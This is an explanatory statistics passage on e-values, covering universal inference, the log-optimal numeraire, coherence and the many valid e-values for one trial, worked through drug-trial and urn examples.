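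For nine successes in 17 patients, the best-fitting rate up to 0.2 is 0.2, so the e-value and the generalised ratio both have the likelihood at 0.2 as their denominator. With even weights over the rates from 0.2 to 1, the e-value is about 33, while the generalised ratio was 91. The difference comes entirely from the numerator. The e-value is what a bettor would receive after dividing a dollar evenly among tickets for every rate from 0.2 to 1. Tickets for rates near 9/17 paid about 91 times their price and tickets for 0.9 paid under 5 cents on the dollar, for a total of about $33. Reporting 91 treats the whole dollar as if it had been on the best ticket, which could be identified only from the data.

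The 33 appeared earlier as a Bayes factor, with even weights above 0.2 and all the weight of the null on 0.2 itself. The Bayes factor of 274, which came from even weights on both sides, isn't an e-value. It averages 1 only if we also average over the rates from 0 to 0.2, and if the rate is exactly 0.2, it averages about 10. So the guarantee holds whatever weights an analyst chooses for the alternative, but it can fail if the analyst also chooses the weights for the null freely.

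We can also base each prediction on earlier patients' results. Suppose we predict success with probability (s + 1)/(m + 2), where s of the m patients so far have improved. The first prediction is 1/2, and if that patient improves, the next is 2/3. We multiply the probabilities predicted for all 17 results, then divide by the highest probability of those results under the null hypothesis. This gives an e-value of about 27, regardless of the order of the nine successes. Because each prediction uses only past results, researchers can stop after any patient and still have an e-value. A running measure with this property is called an e-process.

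Choosing the rival hypothesis after seeing the data is an easy mistake to make. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) consider 14 heads in 20 tosses and divide the likelihood of the best-fitting chance of heads, 0.7, by that of a fair coin. They call the result, 5.18, an e-value that stays valid under optional stopping. That would be true if they had chosen 0.7 before the first toss, but they chose it to fit the data. If the coin were fair, a bettor who was always paid the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting chance of one half or more would get back about $3.60 on average for each dollar bet. An e-value allows an average of at most $1. Averaging the likelihood ratio evenly over the chances above one half gives a valid e-value of about 2.5.

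Universal inference is attractive in practice mainly because it requires few assumptions about the model. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, know of only one test for whether data come from a mixture of normal distributions, and it uses universal inference.

### The log-optimal e-value

Universal inference often produces a ticket that returns less on average than the rules allow. The urn from earlier is either even, with half its balls white, or uneven, with a white share of 1/4 or 3/4. We take "uneven" as the null hypothesis and "even" as the alternative. With 20 draws, the universal inference ticket returns only about 61 cents on average when the urn is uneven. The rules allow a dollar, so a better ticket must exist.

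Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) prove in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* that, for any null hypothesis and a given alternative q, there is a best e-value. They call it the numeraire, a finance term for the asset in which all others are measured. If q is true, no other e-value has a higher expected logarithm, so betting with the numeraire makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds.

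In ordinary models, we can find the numeraire as follows. Consider every weighted average of the distributions in the null hypothesis. Among these, find the one closest to q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and call it p*. (Sometimes only a limit of such averages will do.) The numeraire is

q(x)/p*(x).

This is an e-value because p* is the closest. If shifting a little weight from p* to some member p brought the average closer to q, then p* wouldn't be the closest after all. Written out, that condition says that p(x)/p*(x) averages at most 1 when the data come from q. But

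∑ q(x) × p(x)/p*(x) = ∑ p(x) × q(x)/p*(x),

and the right-hand side is the average payoff of the ticket when p is true.

For the urn, p* gives equal weight to 1/4 and 3/4, by symmetry. Suppose nine of the 20 balls are white. The likelihood ratio for "even" is 5.9 over a share of 1/4 and 53 over a share of 3/4. Universal inference divides by the larger of these two shares' likelihoods, which gives the smaller ratio, 5.9. The numeraire divides by the average of the two likelihoods, which gives 10.7.

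This is also a Bayes factor, with equal weights on the two kinds of uneven urn. The weights follow from the alternative and the requirement that the bet be fair under each member of the null, and they don't describe a stockroom or anybody's beliefs. More generally, Chugg and colleagues write that under mild conditions, once the analyst has chosen weights for the alternative, exactly one set of weights for the null turns the Bayes factor into an e-value.

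In the drug trial, all the weight of p* falls on 0.2, the rate in the null that is hardest to tell apart from a better treatment. The numeraire for even weights above 0.2 is therefore also about 33. The two methods differ only when three or fewer patients improve, because universal inference then divides by the likelihood of a rate below 0.2. If two patients improve, the numeraire is 0.098 and universal inference gives 0.065. Neither value is evidence against the null.

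### Power or coherence

For a fixed alternative, the numeraire is never smaller than the universal inference e-value and is sometimes larger. Both have the same guarantee, so the numeraire is always the better choice by the usual standards of testing.

The numeraire, the larger e-value, can be incoherent, as the urn shows. With nine white balls in 20 draws, it is 10.7 against "the share is 1/4 or 3/4". Against "the share is 1/4", it is the ordinary likelihood ratio, 5.9. A researcher who requires a ratio of 8 would therefore reject "1/4 or 3/4" but keep "1/4", although "1/4" entails "1/4 or 3/4". Like the Bayes factor, the numeraire is incoherent here because it averages over the members of a hypothesis. Universal inference gives 5.9 against both hypotheses.

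Bickel pointed out the conflict in *Coherent testing and safe testing* (2024). This was his contribution to the Royal Statistical Society's discussion of "Safe Testing", the article by Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen that did much to popularise e-values. Someone who, like Bickel, thinks of evidence as grounds for accepting or rejecting hypotheses has a good reason to put up with the weaker bet.

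*The E-measure* (Koning, 2026) defines an E-measure, which assigns evidence to a whole class of hypotheses at once and is coherent by construction. The evidence against each hypothesis equals the least evidence against any hypothesis that implies it. For the urn, the evidence against "1/4 or 3/4" is then the smaller of 5.9 and 53, as in universal inference. Koning derives this rule from more basic axioms about logical impossibility and implication. These axioms resemble Zhang's second axiom in reverse, because they relate implication to evidence against a hypothesis instead of support for it.

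The value 10.7 is better for detecting that a single null hypothesis is false. If the analyst will then ask which parts of the null are still tenable, 5.9 is better because it keeps the answers consistent with each other.

A second reason to keep universal inference is that it produces an e-process, so the guarantee holds however the researcher decides when to stop. The numeraire generally has to be designed for a fixed amount of data. If we recalculate it after every draw and stop when it is high, the average payoff can exceed one dollar.

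### The 21 criteria

On the 21 criteria that they applied to the generalised likelihood ratio, Chugg and colleagues rate e-values twice, asking whether all of them meet a criterion and whether at least some do. These are the ratings that matter most here:

| Criterion | Simple likelihood ratio | Subjective Bayes factor | All e-values | Some e-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles composite hypotheses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
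| Limits error rates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs no rival hypothesis | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same for every analyst | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Coherent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Favours the truth as data accumulate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combines sources that may be dependent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the same answer for pooled and separate data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows optional stopping within a study | Yes | Yes, without error rates | No | Yes |

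(The simple ratio fails on coherence only because the question doesn't arise for simple hypotheses.)

The paper warns against treating its list of criteria as a scorecard, but concludes that e-values satisfy the largest set of criteria among measures that can handle composite hypotheses, even counting only the criteria that all e-values satisfy. A simple count of its ratings doesn't support this, since e-values in general fully meet 12 criteria and subjective Bayes factors meet 14. The conclusion holds only if a measure must come with error rates to pass the six criteria about combining studies and stopping early, which a frequentist would require but a Bayesian wouldn't. The last column also makes e-values look too good, because different e-values earn the different marks and, as the paper says, no single one meets every criterion.

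The case for e-values is strongest where one study leads to another. In one example, a trial of 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1, and an optimistic boss pays for 30 more. The usual methods for combining the two p-values don't work, because they assume that the second batch would have been collected whatever the first one showed. In a variation, the boss offers the money after hearing only that the result was promising, then hears the actual figure and withdraws the offer. The p-value from the 50 patients is still invalid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial. With e-values, the researchers can multiply the e-values from whatever studies take place.

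But the product need not match the analysis of the pooled data. When the drug trial took place in two hospitals with very different results, multiplying their separate Bayes factors gave 476 instead of the correct 33. The 476 is still a valid e-value against "at most 0.2". It uses the alternative that each hospital has its own success rate, drawn separately from the range above 0.2, and the data happened to fit that alternative better than a single shared rate.

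### Many e-values for one trial

The authors' own main reservation is that there can be many e-values for the same problem. Suppose the two hospitals instead had five successes in eight patients and four in nine. We could then estimate the success rate at one hospital and use it as the alternative at the other. All of the following are valid e-values against "the success rate is at most 0.2", provided the researcher chose the method in advance:

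| Method | E-value |
|---|---|
| Alternative of exactly 0.5 | 89 |
| Even weights from 0.2 to 1 | 33 |
| Predictions learned patient by patient | 27 |
| Rate from the second hospital, tested at the first | 18 |
| The generalised ratio of 91, divided by 5.86 | 16 |
| Conversion of the p-value of 0.0026 | 10 |
| Alternative of exactly 0.8 | 4 |
| Rate from the first hospital, tested at the second | 2.2 |

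The fifth row corrects the generalised ratio by dividing it by the sum calculated above, which makes the numerator a proper distribution. This works for a trial fixed at 17 patients. But the divisor changes with the number of patients, and Polson and colleagues point out that ratios corrected this way don't in general form an e-process.

The sixth row uses 1/(2√p), one of many formulas that turn a p-value into an e-value. The simpler formula 1/p, which would give nearly 390, badly fails the definition of an e-value, as Mulder (2024) notes in *Comment on “Safe Testing” by Grünwald, de Heide, and Koolen*. When p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of 1/p is infinite.

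A reader who learns only that the e-value was 4 can't tell whether the data were weak or the bet was poor. The paper replies that p-values and Bayes factors also leave the analyst a choice, and that likelihoodists have several generalisations of the ratio to choose from. That is fair, but it puts e-values in the same position as the Bayes factor, which likelihoodists rejected partly because it depends on the analyst's weights. Log-optimality determines which e-value to use only when there is a single alternative q. For a composite alternative, the paper acknowledges that the best e-value can be defined in several ways, which lead to quite different numbers. It also acknowledges that there is less agreement about the right standard than frequentists have about the power of a test.

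The choice can also be abused. A researcher who calculates all eight and publishes the 89 is again choosing after seeing the data. Grunwald (2025), in slides for a talk promoting e-values, admits that "e-hacking" is possible, though harder than p-hacking. A researcher who can't decide between e-values can legitimately average them instead. Any average with weights set in advance is also an e-value, even if all the e-values come from the same patients. For example, the two hospital methods average to about 10.

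### Evidence against what?

E-values don't need the explicit rival that the law of likelihood requires. Suppose patients rate their relief on a scale from 0 to 1, and the null hypothesis is that the average rating is at most 0.2. This allows distributions of any shape, so there is no convenient likelihood function. But for a rating x, the ticket that pays

1 + λ(x − 0.2), with λ between 0 and 5,

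never pays a negative amount and averages at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. After many high ratings the bettor is rich, and we have evidence against the null without having said what else might be true.

Every bet implies a rival to the null hypothesis. For any p in the null, multiplying p(x) by E(x) and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives a distribution q for which E(x) is at most q(x)/p(x). If patients can only score 0 or 1 and λ is 1.875, the ticket pays 2.5 for a success and 0.625 for a failure, which is the likelihood ratio for a rate of 0.5 over one of 0.2. In less tidy cases, q differs from one member of the null to the next.

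The alternative hypothesis implied by an e-value may be one that nobody would believe. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that compresses their output with a program such as zip. If the program shortens a string of bits by ten bits, the e-value against the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The implied alternative is a distribution that gives more probability to strings zip can shorten. The result is strong evidence against fair tosses, but nobody takes it as evidence that this distribution produced the bits.

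Small e-values are even harder to interpret. A ticket that always pays one dollar is an e-value, and it stays at 1 however false the null hypothesis is. A careless bet can lose nearly all its money for reasons that have little to do with the null. If one patient out of 17 had improved, the numeraire with even weights above 0.2 would have been 0.072. Its reciprocal, about 14, is not an e-value against "above 0.2", because it would average more than 5 at a true rate of 0.21, and an e-value must average at most 1 under every rate in the hypothesis it tests.

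To measure evidence against "above 0.2" we need a separate bet. For the nine successes observed, universal inference with even weights from 0 to 0.2 gives an e-value of 0.0013, or about 1/755. The e-value in the other direction was 33. Under the general law, the ratios in the two directions are always reciprocals, here 91 and 1/91. The two e-values aren't, because each one compares an average over one hypothesis with the best-fitting member of the hypothesis being tested.

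E-values can also violate the strict likelihood principle. The two researchers who each got six heads in 20 tosses had proportional likelihood functions but p-values of 5.8% and 3.2%, which the formula 1/(2√p) converts to e-values of 2.1 and 2.8. Universal inference with weights chosen in advance gives the same e-value in both designs. Even the best e-values have been rated as only partly satisfying the principle, because theorists have not yet defined e-processes for arbitrary observed events.

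E-values seem to extend the mathematics of the likelihood ratio but not the law of likelihood. When both hypotheses are simple, the log-optimal e-value is the likelihood ratio. When the null is composite, the 1/k bound still holds and the e-value can still be read as the return on a bet against the null, but it no longer compares how well the two hypotheses explain the data. A regulator who wants to limit how often useless drugs get approved can use an e-value of 33 directly. A doctor can't use it to find out how much better "above 0.2" explains the results than "at most 0.2", because it measures only how well one particular bet against "at most 0.2" did.

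Polson and colleagues make a related Bayesian criticism. They don't dispute the guarantee, but they argue that a valid measure of evidence isn't necessarily a good one. They show that if evidence has to come from coherent predictions scored by the logarithm of their probability, it must take the form of a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. In their view, the cutoff for acting on it should come from priors and losses, not from the 1/k bound. They accept Markov's inequality, which turns the average payoff into that bound, as a justification for when to stop, but they use the likelihood ratio to interpret the evidence. Their approach restores the comparison between hypotheses, but a composite hypothesis on either side again needs weights over the simple hypotheses it contains.
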